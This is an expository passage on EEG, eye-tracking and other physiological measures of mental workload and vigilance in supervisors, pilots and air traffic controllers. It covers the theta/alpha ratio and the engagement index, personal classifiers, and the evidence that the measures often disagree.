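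The other method, independent component analysis, splits the recordings from all the electrodes into sources that vary independently. The researcher judges which sources look like blinks, muscles or heartbeat, deletes them and recombines the rest. Page and colleagues checked the result with an index of eye contamination, which fell from 6.07 to 2.18. They attribute the remaining contamination to the brain's own response to blinking, so even a well-cleaned recording may change with the number of blinks.

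Muscles in the jaw, neck and forehead also produce fast electrical activity, which EEG picks up across a wide range of frequencies, including beta. A supervisor who clenches his teeth when traffic builds up can produce "beta power" that doesn't come from his brain. The 30 Hz filter removes only the muscle activity above the beta band.

A simple check is to count and report the blinks. *How Neurophysiological Measures Can be Used to Enhance the Evaluation* shows, for controllers of remote airport towers, that the forehead electrode is enough to count them. If the blink rate differs between conditions, a difference in frontal theta is more suspect.

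### The theta/alpha ratio and the engagement index

The theta/alpha ratio, also called the task load index, is

theta/alpha ratio = θ(Fz) / α(Pz).

The ratio of theta to alpha power combines two changes that researchers often see when a task gets harder. Theta power rises at the front of the head, which researchers link to working memory and to keeping control of several tasks. Alpha power falls toward the back of the head as people direct their attention to what is in front of them. Dividing theta by alpha should make the combined change easier to detect than either change alone.

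In *Estimating Brain Load from the EEG*, Holm, Lukander and colleagues (2009) needed only these two channels, and proposed building them into a small wearable device. The ratio rose with the number of tasks people did at once and with how long they had been awake, even after a normal night's sleep. Holm and colleagues count both as load on the brain, but a supervisor's manager would want to know whether a rise came from the tasks or from the time awake.

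The engagement index is meant to show how far a person is attending to a task:

engagement index = β / (α + θ).

The reasoning behind the index is that beta power goes with alertness and active processing, while alpha and theta power go with rest and drowsiness. In *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, Freeman (1995) summed the power from electrodes Cz, Pz, P3 and P4. He counted 4–8 Hz as theta, 8–13 Hz as alpha and only 13–22 Hz as beta, and updated the index every two seconds over a 40-second window.

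Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, chose this formula by letting each of several indices switch a cockpit-like task between manual and automatic. They reasoned that a good index should stay stable when the switching counteracts its changes and become unstable when the switching reinforces them. This formula fitted that pattern best, though Freeman points out that only six people took part. He repeated the comparison of three formulas with 36 students, and this one again performed best.

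The test shows that the index responds to the difference between steering and watching, but it is weaker evidence that the index measures attention. People who steer also move a hand, and movement changes the activity under central electrodes such as Cz. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures* avoided central electrodes for this reason.

The following invented band powers, in square microvolts, show how both formulas work:

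| Invented band power | Resting operator | Busy operator |
|---|---|---|
| Theta at Fz | 6 | 9 |
| Alpha at Pz | 12 | 6 |
| Theta, average of Cz, Pz, P3 and P4 | 5 | 5 |
| Alpha, average of the same four | 11 | 7 |
| Beta, average of the same four | 4 | 4.8 |
| **Theta/alpha ratio** | 6 / 12 = **0.5** | 9 / 6 = **1.5** |
| **Engagement index** | 4 / (11 + 5) = **0.25** | 4.8 / (7 + 5) = **0.40** |

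Both indices rise, and much of the rise comes from the fall in alpha. But theta is in the numerator of the theta/alpha ratio and the denominator of the engagement index. If the busy operator's theta had also risen to 10 at the four electrodes further back, his engagement index would have been 4.8 / 17, or 0.28, hardly more than at rest, while his theta/alpha ratio would still have been 1.5.

Ratios also become unreliable when the denominator is close to zero. If a loose electrode makes the busy operator's alpha reading drop from 6 to 0.1, his theta/alpha ratio jumps from 1.5 to 90. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *From signal to construct evidence*, in which 40 pilots wore dry-electrode headbands while flying a small aircraft. The largest ratio in their data was 156 times the median. The ratio had seemed related to pilots' ratings of their own situation awareness, with a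 standardised coefficient of 0.18. Leaving out one pilot changed the coefficient to 2.56, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

They recommend either setting a rule for extreme values in advance or using a version of the ratio with an upper limit. One such version is θ / (θ + α), which always lies between 0 and 1. It gives 0.33 for the resting operator, 0.60 for the busy one and 0.99 for the loose electrode. The last value is still wrong, but it can no longer outweigh everyone else's data. Xu and colleagues measured both bands on the forehead, so their result is weak evidence about the ratio of theta at Fz to alpha at Pz in a laboratory.

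### Conflicting findings on theta and alpha

The expected pattern, more frontal theta and less parietal alpha, is common in the studies that Ismail and Karwowski reviewed. *ICA-Derived EEG Correlates to Mental Fatigue, Effort, and Workload* reports it in a realistic air traffic control simulation. But there are many exceptions. Idesis and colleagues describe an experiment in which higher load lowered alpha and left theta unchanged while people memorised material, but raised theta and left alpha unchanged while they recognised it. They also cite a study in which neither band was related to load, and another in which theta, alpha and beta all rose.

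Puma, Matton and colleagues (2017), in *Using theta and alpha band power to assess cognitive workload*, found that alpha and theta power both rose as people went from one subtask to three, then levelled off when performance began to drop. The people who performed best had the lowest power in both bands. When both bands rise together, the theta/alpha ratio can stay the same even though load has increased. For example, if the resting operator's theta doubles to 12 and his alpha doubles to 24, the ratio remains 0.5.

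One possible explanation is that alpha depends on the kind of mental work. Looking at a display tends to suppress it. Ismail and Karwowski cite experiments in which alpha rose with the number of items people were holding in memory, and some researchers think that strong alpha activity reflects the brain shutting out visual input. A controller might then show less alpha while searching the radar picture for a conflict, and more a moment later while working out a solution in his head. An average over 30 seconds would mix these two kinds of work.

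Bjegojević, Pušica and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks*, compared the indices in a larger experiment. Sixty people, mostly postgraduate students, did an adapted version of the NASA test. Their main job was to click on a gauge whenever a marker appeared beside it. In other periods, each about five and a half minutes long, they also answered radio messages, managed fuel tanks, or did both. At the end they repeated the main job alone. The researchers excluded three people who missed too many markers and analysed data from the other 57.

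Reaction times and ratings of difficulty both rose with the demands. The theta/alpha ratio separated the hardest period from the two easiest, but no other pair of periods. The engagement index did worse, because it did not separate the hardest period from either of the easiest. It did differ between the first and last periods, in which the task was identical, and between the last period and the one with the fuel tanks. People with a higher index also tended to react more slowly, which is unexpected for a measure of attention. The researchers suggest that the index reflects the effort of keeping up performance. A simpler ratio, beta divided by alpha, followed the changes in demand more closely.

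These differences were moderate, since even the hardest period had an average difficulty rating below 7 out of 10, but most differences in load during a supervisor's shift are moderate too. Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025) reviewed 83 studies in *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* and concluded that band power cannot reliably separate the levels between very low and very high load. They add that an increase in theta can also mean drowsiness, and that only some people show the increase.

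### Replacing the formula with a personal classifier

A fixed formula depends on theta rising and alpha falling in everyone under load. A personal classifier avoids this assumption because it is trained on the person's own recordings. Aricò and colleagues recorded each trainee handling three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic before the experiment, and used the two recordings as the labelled examples.

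The software had dozens of candidate features, each the power at one electrode in one half-hertz step, from frontal theta and parietal alpha. It first picked the feature that best separated the easy windows from the hard ones, then added the one that helped most in combination with it, and so on. It dropped any feature that had become redundant. With enough features the software could fit every accident of those six minutes and fail on the next six, so it stopped when a further feature barely improved the separation. The result was a weighted sum:

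y(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + b,

where each f is the power of a chosen feature in the window at time t, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Averaging y over 30 seconds gave the workload index.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software selected theta at Fz with a weight of 0.1 and alpha at Pz with a weight of −0.05, and that b is 0.2. The resting operator from the table would score 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.2, and the busy one 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. For somebody whose alpha rises under load, as in the experiment by Puma and colleagues, the alpha weight would be positive.

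The software labels each window as high or low load by comparing its score with a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the hard windows but also wrongly flags more of the easy ones. Aricò and colleagues chose the best compromise for each trainee, which averaged 0.48. To estimate accuracy, they repeatedly trained the classifier on nine tenths of the calibration recording and tested it on the remaining tenth. It labeled 75 percent of the windows correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

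Such figures can easily be too high. Two-second windows that start an eighth of a second apart share 94 percent of their data. Unless each tenth of the data is an unbroken stretch of time, nearly identical windows will end up in both the training and test sets. The traffic scenarios that followed provide better evidence. When the trainees worked without any help from the system, their index was significantly higher in the hard five minutes than in the easy five.

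A classifier will use whatever differs between the two calibration recordings. Hard traffic increases mental load, but it also puts more aircraft on the screen and makes the controller talk and move the mouse more. Limiting the candidate features to frontal theta and parietal alpha reduces this risk without removing it. The drone experiment by Fernandez Rojas and colleagues has a similar problem. A classifier using nineteen EEG features distinguished four conditions with 82 percent accuracy, against 25 percent by chance. But the conditions differed in how delayed and choppy the drone's video was, so the classifier may partly have detected the brain's response to choppy video.

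Calibration can also be limited to setting cut-offs. *Toward a Hybrid Passive BCI for the Modulation of Sustained Attention* notes that the engagement index had proved unstable for controlling games. The study kept the index's formula but set the cut-offs from a calibration with each person.

There is evidence that theta is more task-specific than alpha or beta. In *Continuous decoding of cognitive load from electroencephalography*, classifiers that used only alpha or only beta features could tell high load from low load both in the task they were trained on and in a different one. Classifiers that used only theta, or only the slower delta band, did considerably worse. The calibration task should therefore resemble the supervisor's real job as closely as possible, especially if the classifier depends on frontal theta.

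### Responses to single events

Band power describes the brain's ongoing activity over seconds. An event-related potential is the brain's response to one kind of event, such as a tone. Measuring it relies on EEG's fine timing. The response to a single tone is usually too small to see among the other activity, so researchers play the tone many times, line up the recordings at the moment it starts, and average them. The response remains in the average because it is about the same each time, while the other activity largely cancels out because it is unrelated to the tone. The amount left over is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tones.

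Suppose, using invented numbers, that the response is 5 microvolts high and the background activity is 20 microvolts. After averaging over 16 tones, the remaining background is 20 / √16 = 5 microvolts, as large as the response. After 100 tones, it is 2 microvolts, and the response stands out clearly.

Researchers name the peaks in the average by direction and approximate time. The P300 is a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after the event. It is largest for rare or important events, and researchers often produce it by playing a series of identical tones with an occasional different one. The P300 to the different tone usually gets smaller when people also have a demanding task to do. Ismail and Karwowski report that several other peaks also tend to get smaller and come later during a demanding task.

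The usual interpretation is that the main task leaves less capacity for processing the tone. The second task described earlier relies on the same logic, but there the operator presses a button at each tone, while here no response is needed. Ignoring the tones may improve the measurement. Idesis and colleagues describe an experiment in which the peaks reflected task difficulty more clearly when people ignored the tones than when they counted them. Ignored tones get only the capacity left over from the main task, whereas people who count have to reserve some for the tones however hard that task is.

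Ismail and Karwowski describe research on inattentional deafness, in which people absorbed in a difficult visual task fail to notice a sound they would normally hear. A controller whose response to irrelevant tones shrinks might miss an alarm for the same reason.

The method is slow. If an odd tone comes every ten seconds, 100 of them take almost 17 minutes, which is too long to catch a short peak in load. Using fewer tones is quicker but makes the measurement noisier. The tones also add sound to a room where people are listening to radios and alarms, and Page and colleagues object that this makes the working conditions artificial. A smaller P300 also does not always mean a higher load. Idesis and colleagues cite one study in which the P300 shrank with fatigue and another in which it did not.

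Page and colleagues therefore tried using blinks as the event. They removed the electrical trace of the eyelid, lined up the EEG at each blink and averaged it. The averaged signal had one peak about 300 milliseconds after the blink and another at about 550, which they interpret as the brain taking in the scene again when the eyes reopen. The response varied with task difficulty, and the method required no added sounds. But they could use only blinks at least three seconds away from the next, and the eight participants blinked about 40 percent less often at high difficulty than at low, so a measurement takes longer when the task is harder.

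## Do the measures agree about workload, and does combining them help?

An eye tracker and an EEG cap together provide a dozen or more indices that researchers expect to change with load, and the NASA-TLX questionnaire provides another. If they all measure the same quantity, they should agree about which of two tasks imposes more load.

Measures of workload should agree about tasks, people and moments. When a task gets harder, every measure should change in the direction of higher load. People with high readings on one measure should have high readings on the others. The measures should also rise and fall together as one person's shift gets busier and quieter. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, find that the measures sometimes disagree even about tasks, and often show no agreement about people.

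### A test with 150 people

Most EEG experiments are too small to show whether measures agree about individual people's workload. In *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) had 150 people do military monitoring tasks in a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle. One task was to spot threatening people in a video feed, and the other was to notice changes in the icons that marked friendly and hostile forces on a map. People did one task in some scenarios and both at once in others.

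The researchers recorded EEG, eye movements and the heart's electrical activity. They used ultrasound to measure how fast blood flowed to the brain, and infrared light to measure oxygen in the frontal cortex. Participants rated their workload as well.

Fixation duration and the theta/alpha ratio differed between one task and two. Fixations were shorter when people had two windows to watch, although researchers often expect load to lengthen them. Other measures differed mainly between the two single tasks. People rated the icon task as more demanding than the video task, and during the icon task they showed more frontal theta, more oxygen in the frontal cortex and less variation in the time between heartbeats.

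But the measures did not agree about which people had a higher workload. Each measure was reliable, since people with a high reading in one scenario tended to have a high reading in the others. Yet a high reading on one sensor barely predicted the reading on another, and the correlations between the sensors and the ratings hardly exceeded chance. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2014) also reports a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many measures. Each factor reflected only one response system, such as the heart or the eyes, and no general workload factor appeared. When the researchers analysed how much each person changed between low and high load, heart rate variability and frontal oxygen seemed to form a common factor, which they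 interpret as effort.

Measures can all respond to a task and still be unrelated, because an average over many people can reveal a change that is small compared with the differences between those people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harder task raises a measure by 0.3 standard deviations on average, where the standard deviation describes how much the change varies from person to person. With 150 people, the standard error of the average is 1/√150, or about 0.08 standard deviations. The average change is nearly four times as large, so it is statistically significant. But if the changes follow a bell curve, the measure rises in only 62 percent of people. If a second measure behaves the same way but is unrelated to the first, both averages will rise significantly, but in 47 percent of people one measure will rise while the other falls.

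Low correlations between measures across people matter less when the task has a strong effect. If a harder task widened everybody's pupils by 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres and raised everybody's theta by 10 to 30 percent, the effect would be visible in every person on either measure. The correlation between the two could still be zero, because the people with the largest pupil response need not have the largest theta response. So the experiment with 150 people doesn't rule out that two measures rise and fall together in one supervisor from minute to minute. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that the evidence for agreement within a person may be stronger.

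### Why do the measures disagree?

Noise in the sensors is the simplest explanation. Random error lowers the correlation between two measures according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.8 and reflect the same quantity, they should still correlate at 0.8. The measures in the ground-vehicle experiment were reliable, so random error cannot explain why they hardly correlated.

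However, a measure can be reliable because it picks up stable differences between people that have nothing to do with workload. Raw EEG power, for example, depends partly on skull thickness. Comparing each person's hard and easy conditions removes much of this effect but makes random error relatively larger. If the readings in two conditions each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate with each other at 0.8, the reliability of the difference is only (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Changes on two such sensors could then correlate at no more than about 0.5, even if both reflected the same load perfectly apart from this error. Random error may therefore hide some of the agreement between measures on how strongly people respond to a harder task.

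Ratings have their own faults. They depend on memory, and Matthews and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that they can give too much weight to peaks in load. People also tend to rate how the task affects them rather than how much effort they put into it. In a driving simulator, people rated their effort as lower when the lanes were wider, although they drove considerably faster, which presumably took more effort. Some people may also misread the NASA-TLX scale for their own performance, which runs from "perfect" to "failure". Researchers routinely compare heart rate with a resting baseline, but they rarely get a similar baseline for ratings by checking how demanding a person finds a trivial task.

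Higher workload ratings correlated with worse performance in only four of the ten attention-demanding tasks listed in the 2019 paper. For the ground-vehicle simulation, the correlation was −0.23 for noticing changed icons and −0.02 for spotting threats. Inaccurate ratings can explain why the ratings disagree with the sensors, but not why the sensors disagree with one another.

A better explanation is that the sensors respond to different demands. In the ground-vehicle experiment, adding a second window to watch changed people's eye movements, while abstract icons changed their theta and heart readings. Charles and Nixon (2017), in *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load*, found that people blinked less in tasks with a high visual load. Blink counts correlated with all six NASA-TLX scales in a tracking task, but only with mental demand when people monitored a system and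 managed resources.

The 2019 paper also describes four simulation studies in which harder conditions always raised the ratings but produced a different pattern of bodily responses each time. In one of them, 81 people did three kinds of task in a simulated nuclear control room. Detecting changes in gauges was the most demanding task according to the ratings and frontal oxygen, but the least demanding according to EEG. Checking that controls were set correctly was the most demanding according to heart rate and blood flow. A designer trying to relieve the operators would therefore have simplified a different task depending on the sensor. *Investigating The Universality And Comprehensive Ability Of Measures* (Abich, 2013) looked for a measure or set of measures that worked for all tasks, found none, and recommended choosing measures to suit the task.

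Workload may also not be one thing. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock note that the most cited papers define it differently. One defines it as the cost to a person of reaching a level of performance, and another as the relation between the mental resources a task requires and those a person has. They also argue that researchers began to use the term in the 1970s and 1980s without having discovered anything it names. They doubt that the measures would agree closely enough to be interchangeable even with perfect sensors and expert self-observers, because how people judge their own state, how their bodies respond and how they divide their attention are different matters. They regard the question as open, and suggest that researchers could simply use whatever measure predicts something important, such as errors, without claiming that it measures workload.

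The evidence makes it hard to defend using a single number for how overloaded a controller is, though it is still compatible with the idea that a controller can have too much to do. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues advise particular caution when judging an individual operator.

### Does a raised signal mean a high load?

A signal that always rises with load can also rise for other reasons. The review *Mental workload and driving* lists physical exertion and emotional state among the other influences on physiological measures. An experiment that compares easy and hard tasks shows how often the signal is high when load is high. Someone monitoring a supervisor has to judge how likely a high signal is to mean high load, which also depends on how common high load is.

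Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sensor flags 80 percent of overloaded minutes and 10 percent of all other minutes. In a laboratory where half of 1,000 minutes are overloaded, it flags 400 overloaded minutes and 50 others, so 89 percent of the flags are right. In a control room where only 50 of 1,000 minutes are overloaded, it flags 40 overloaded minutes and 95 others, so only 30 percent of the flags are right, even though the sensor works as well as before. This is a serious problem for the many supervisors who spend most of their time in quiet conditions.

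Knowing the situation makes the measures easier to interpret. A raised signal is stronger evidence of high workload when traffic has just doubled than when the controller has just stood up to stretch.

### Which measures separate levels of load?

Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026), in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, tested eight kinds of recording at once at the German Aerospace Center. Fourteen airline pilots each spent about an hour in an Airbus A320 simulator, with the autopilot handling most of the flight. About every 22 seconds, they heard a new heading. At level 0 they set that heading, and at levels 1, 2 and 3 they set the one they had heard one, two or three headings earlier. They also had to correct the altitude whenever it drifted more than 40 feet from 20,000 feet.

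The pilots' average workload rating rose from 1.2 (very low) at level 0 to 4.0 (high) at level 3. The four levels form six pairs, and the table shows for which pairs each measure showed a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Pairs of levels it separated |
|---|---|
| Workload rating | All six |
| Deoxygenated blood in the left frontal cortex | All except 0 and 1 |
| Heart rate | 0 and 2, 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 1 and 3 |
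| Theta at Fz | 0 and 2, 0 and 3, 1 and 3 |
| Share of headings set correctly | 0 and 3, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 |
| Theta at F3 | 0 and 3 |
| Skin conductance | 0 and 3 |
| Breathing rate | 1 and 3 |
| Theta at F4 | None |
| Alpha at Pz, P3 and P4 | None |
| Share of time looking at each display | None |
| Number of gaze shifts between displays | None |

Theta at Fz never separated neighbouring load levels, so it detected only fairly large differences in load. Alpha did not change significantly, so dividing theta by alpha would probably have added more noise than information.

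The failure of the gaze measures is only weak evidence against eye tracking in general. The harder levels required the pilots to remember more, but the displays they needed to look at stayed the same. Hamann and colleagues suggest that gaze might change in more realistic flights, where pilots have to gather information from more displays. They did not test pupil size or blinks, and with so few pilots they could easily have missed small effects.

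Another memory experiment gave almost the opposite result for EEG. In *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures*, Hogervorst, Brouwer and van Erp (2014) had fourteen people watch a series of letters. In the easiest condition, they looked for an X. In the harder ones, they judged whether each letter matched the one shown one or two places earlier. Alpha power distinguished the easiest condition from the hardest, and every EEG measure except theta at Fz performed well above chance. Hamann and colleagues suspect that alpha failed in their cockpit study because the pilots kept switching between headings and altitude. If so, alpha may also be a poor measure for supervisors who divide their attention among several displays.

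The letter experiment also gives a reason to be careful about the pilots' heart rates. In group averages, heart rate was among the measures most strongly related to load. But it classified one person's load poorly, because it fell during the session and this drift could outweigh the effect of the task. The group averages hid the drift because easy and hard blocks were spread evenly over the session. Hamann and colleagues also mixed the order of their levels and compared averages, so their result does not show that heart rate would work for monitoring one pilot.

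Reviews of the wider literature find similar inconsistency. Across the 91 studies in *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload*, EEG measures were significantly related to workload 73 percent of the time, eye movement measures 67 percent, and heart and circulation measures 76 percent. These percentages do not show how strong the relation was, and they are probably too high because studies that find no significant relation are less likely to be published.

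*Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025) covers 35 studies of people in real or nearly real working conditions. Pupils usually widened under load, including in a chemical plant and in logistics work, but one study of surgeons found no significant effect. Fixations became less frequent under load in another study of surgeons and more frequent in a study of construction work. EEG was somewhat more consistent. Frontal theta rose with load in air traffic controllers, and theta also rose in operators of a chemical control room. However, the review gives the direction of the change in theta for only a handful of studies, so there were few chances for a conflicting result.

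### How much does combining sensors add?

Combining two measures can help if they make different errors. Suppose a researcher puts two measures on the same scale and averages them. If they correlate with the target at r₁ and r₂, and with each other at r₁₂, the average correlates with the target at

r = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + r₁₂)).

The more closely the two measures agree, the larger the denominator and the smaller the gain from combining them. Combining two identical measures adds nothing. Disagreement between the sensors is therefore useful, as long as each one tracks load.

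*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) combined gaze and EEG data from five aerospace students as they searched for wildfires with simulated drones. The students began with three drones and received more in two later phases, each ten minutes long. The researchers compared the sensor readings with a task index, a running count of problems the students had left unattended, such as low fuel or poor communications.

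On average, the EEG index (theta divided by alpha) correlated with the task index at 0.628, and gaze entropy at 0.648. An equal mix of the two reached 0.726, a gain of 0.078 over gaze alone. EEG and gaze correlated with each other at 0.561. Simple averaging of two measures with these correlations should give 0.72, which is about what the mix achieved. If EEG and gaze had been uncorrelated, the mix would have reached about 0.90.

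These correlations are much higher than those in the ground-vehicle experiment, but they concern changes within each person over half an hour. The phases always came in order of increasing difficulty, so anything that drifted upwards with time would also correlate with the task index. There is some evidence of such drift. While the students rested after the mission, their average EEG index was about as high as in the middle phase and far above its level during the rest beforehand. Planke and colleagues suspect they did not enforce the final rest strictly enough.

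Another problem with gaze entropy is that it can rise simply because there are more drones to look at. With three drones, a student's gaze can move from one to either of two others, so transition entropy cannot exceed log₂ 2, or 1 bit. With six drones, the limit is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. A student who looked around at random would therefore score higher in the later phases, however hard they were thinking.

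The letter experiment is a stricter test because the screen and the number of button presses were the same at every level. Hogervorst and colleagues trained a classifier for each person on the first three parts of the session and tested it on the last part. The classifiers correctly labeled 86 percent of the two-minute blocks as easy or hard using EEG alone, 75 percent using eye measures alone, and 91 percent using both. The gain of five percentage points over EEG alone was not statistically significant. With 14 people and four test blocks each, it amounts to about three more correct blocks out of 56.

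Adding heart, breathing and skin measures to EEG gave 89 percent accuracy, and adding them to EEG and eye measures together did not help further. When the researchers made the problem harder by using only 30 seconds of data, accuracy fell, but combining sensors still gave no clear benefit. This suggests that the lack of benefit wasn't just due to EEG already being too accurate to improve on. A single electrode, Pz, did about as well as all seven, so a simple EEG device might be as useful as a complicated combination of sensors, at least for this task.

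Studies of control rooms report larger gains, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from combining sensors. In *Fusion of Eye-Tracking and Electroencephalography (EEG) Based Metrics* (Srinivasan, Iqbal and Srinivasan, 2023), ten people dealt with disturbances in a simulated plant, which *Fusion of EEG and Eye-Tracking Based Metrics for Characterizing the Cognitive State* (2022) describes as an ethanol plant. Across 438 tasks, a decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, was 45 percent accurate with EEG from one electrode and about 69 percent accurate with EEG, pupil and gaze data together.

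That is 24 percentage points better than EEG, but the conference abstract gives no accuracy for eye tracking alone. If eye tracking alone had reached 65 percent, adding EEG would have gained only four points. In *Multi-class classification of control room operators' cognitive workload*, Iqbal, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024) sorted load into low, medium and high, and reported that fusion raised accuracy by up to 22 percent. That figure is the largest gain, which is normally the gain over the weakest alternative.

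Some results do show that combining sensors clearly improves on the best single one. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a virtual reality experiment on spotting hazards, where accuracy was 73 percent with eye tracking, 83 percent with EEG and 93 percent with both. However, that experiment classified whether people detected hazards, not their cognitive load. Diarra and colleagues report that EEG predicted load in construction work with 72 percent accuracy, and that adding pulse and skin conductance raised this to 86 percent.

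Combining measures also improved predictions of performance in the ground-vehicle experiment. Ratings of workload and stress explained about 32 percent of the differences between people in noticing changed icons. Adding heart rate variability, fixation duration and beta power raised this to 40 percent. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Metrics For Individual Differences In Eeg Response To Cognitive Workload*, likewise found that the best predictions came from combining stress ratings with heart, eye and EEG measures. Measures that hardly correlate can each improve a prediction, whether or not they measure the same thing.

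A second sensor can also serve as a backup. Movement disturbs EEG and changes in light alter pupil size, so the two measures will often fail at different times. Hamann and colleagues lost the eye-tracking data of two of their fourteen pilots to corrupted files, but still had EEG for both.

When adding sensors greatly improves workload classification outside the laboratory, the extra sensors may be detecting the talking and movement that come with heavy traffic. Hogervorst and colleagues point out that talking changes a controller's breathing, so a breathing sensor could improve the classification without measuring mental load.

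## Can they show that a supervisor's attention has lapsed?

Supervisors' attention can lapse because they become drowsy or start thinking about something else. It can also lapse while they are awake and busy, if they check the automation too rarely. Researchers mostly use EEG to look for drowsiness and wandering thoughts, and eye tracking to look for missed checks.

### EEG signs of fading vigilance

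Alpha power at the back of the head usually falls when people attend to what they see, so it should rise as vigilance fades. Drowsiness also tends to raise theta power. Researchers who use the engagement index expect beta power to fall as vigilance declines.

Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, looked for such changes first in a laboratory and then in air traffic controllers. In the laboratory, thirteen students pressed the space bar whenever a red circle appeared, at random intervals of 1 to 10 seconds. They did this for ten minutes before and ten minutes after a visual search task. Both times, they reacted significantly more slowly in the ninth minute than in the first, so the researchers used the first minute as the example of high vigilance and the ninth as the example of low vigilance. The researchers left out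 electrodes over the centre of the head because of the hand movements.

As vigilance fell, alpha power rose at the back of the head, as expected. But beta power and gamma power, which is activity faster than beta, rose at the front, whereas the engagement index is based on beta falling. The students may have been making more effort to stay attentive. They may also have been tensing their foreheads, since muscle activity produces signals at the same frequencies.

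Sebastiani and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each student on one ten-minute session and tested it on the other. Its output, a vigilance index, tended to be lower in the minutes when the student reacted more slowly, but the correlation was only −0.24, so the index accounted for about 6 percent of the minute-to-minute variation in reaction time. Some of that 6 percent may arise only because the index and reaction time both changed steadily over the ten minutes.

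The controllers' data came from the Munich simulation. The paper's methods section mentions fourteen controllers, but its abstract gives ten, which fits the reported statistics. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each controller on a 15-minute calibration run under full automation. They labelled the first five minutes, when they asked two questions about the traffic, as high vigilance and the last five as low. The same three features changed as in the laboratory, namely alpha at the back of the head and beta and gamma at the front. In the later 45-minute scenarios, the classifiers separated high from low vigilance with up to 84 percent accuracy.

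That figure is the accuracy at whichever cut-off worked best on the recording being tested, whereas a monitor in a control room would need a cut-off fixed in advance. Also, only the clock and the two early questions determined which of the controllers' minutes counted as low vigilance, while the students had at least become slower. Anything that changes steadily while a person sits still wearing an electrode cap, such as posture, muscle tension or the contact between electrode and skin, could help a classifier tell early minutes from late ones. The index also fell from beginning to end in the scenario where the system lowered the automation whenever vigilance dropped, although that scenario gave the controllers more to do.

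Eye tracking provides a partial check. Di Flumeri and colleagues measured how long the controllers took to look at each new aircraft after it appeared. The controllers took longer under constant high automation than when the automation adapted to them, which is consistent with lower vigilance. But within the constant scenario, the delay did not differ between segments that the researchers classed as high and low in vigilance. The first look should have come later in the low segments if the classification captured how ready a controller was to notice new traffic. With so few controllers, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the comparison within the constant scenario is the closest to ordinary supervision.

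Sebastiani and colleagues also tested how few electrodes the method needs. Using only two lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 percent in the students and 4 to 17 percent in the controllers. They call this reduction slight, but a 17 percent drop would take a classifier from 84 percent accuracy to about 70 percent, when guessing gives 50. They also warn that a two-electrode version may be worse at distinguishing changes in vigilance from changes in workload. Even with the larger set of electrodes, the software discarded about 18 percent of the two-second windows because of interference, so a live monitor would have had gaps.

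### Does the engagement index predict missed signals?

A direct way to test an attention index is to see whether it predicts slow or missed responses. Bjegojević and colleagues could do this because their participants had to respond to a marker beside a gauge 60 times in each period. A marker counted as missed if the participant didn't respond within ten seconds.

People with a higher engagement index reacted more slowly. The correlation was 0.37, and for the simpler ratio of beta to alpha it was 0.31. The theta/alpha ratio was not related to reaction time. Bjegojević and colleagues suggest that people with a high index were engaged with the radio messages and fuel tanks, which delayed their response to the gauges. If so, the index measures engagement with everything on the screen and is a poor guide to whether the person is watching any particular part of it. They also cite an experiment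 in real flight, where the index was higher in difficult flying conditions and pilots missed more of the sounds they were supposed to detect.

The explanation does not cover everything, however. In the opening period people had no radio messages or fuel tanks to deal with, yet those with a higher index still tended to be slower (a rank correlation of 0.29). When people repeated the same task in the closing period, their index was higher but they rated their focus as lower, which fits the researchers' view that the index reflects effort. The researchers also describe a 40-minute vigilance experiment by Kamzanova and colleagues in which the index rose towards the end. In that experiment, power in the lower part of the alpha band responded better to changes in the task than the index did.

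The index did not predict missed markers. In a regression with all the measures, slow reactions, uneven reactions and a high rating of difficulty each predicted more misses. The ratio of beta to alpha added nothing significant, and neither did the engagement index when the researchers used it instead. They also tried a range of machine-learning models and report a correlation of 0.96 between the best model's predictions and the actual misses. That correlation implies that the model accounted for about 92 percent of the variation, but in cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to train it, it accounted for only 32 percent. The higher figure probably comes from testing the model on its training data. The model also relied mainly on reaction times, which are not available for a supervisor who has nothing to react to.

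This was a hard test for EEG, because the researchers averaged each index over five and a half minutes, while a lapse may last only a few seconds. There were also few lapses to predict. People missed about two markers out of 60 in the hardest period, but averaged only 0.02 and 0.07 missed markers in the two periods with only the gauges. Those two periods most resemble supervision, though a marker still came every few seconds.

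### A drowsy operator can look like a busy one

Theta is difficult to interpret because it rises both with mental effort and with drowsiness. The effect on the theta/alpha ratio depends on what alpha does at the same time. The following band powers are invented, and for simplicity the same theta and alpha values serve for both indices:

| Invented values | Resting but alert | Busy | Drowsy |
|---|---|---|---|
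| Theta | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Alpha | 12 | 8 | 16 |
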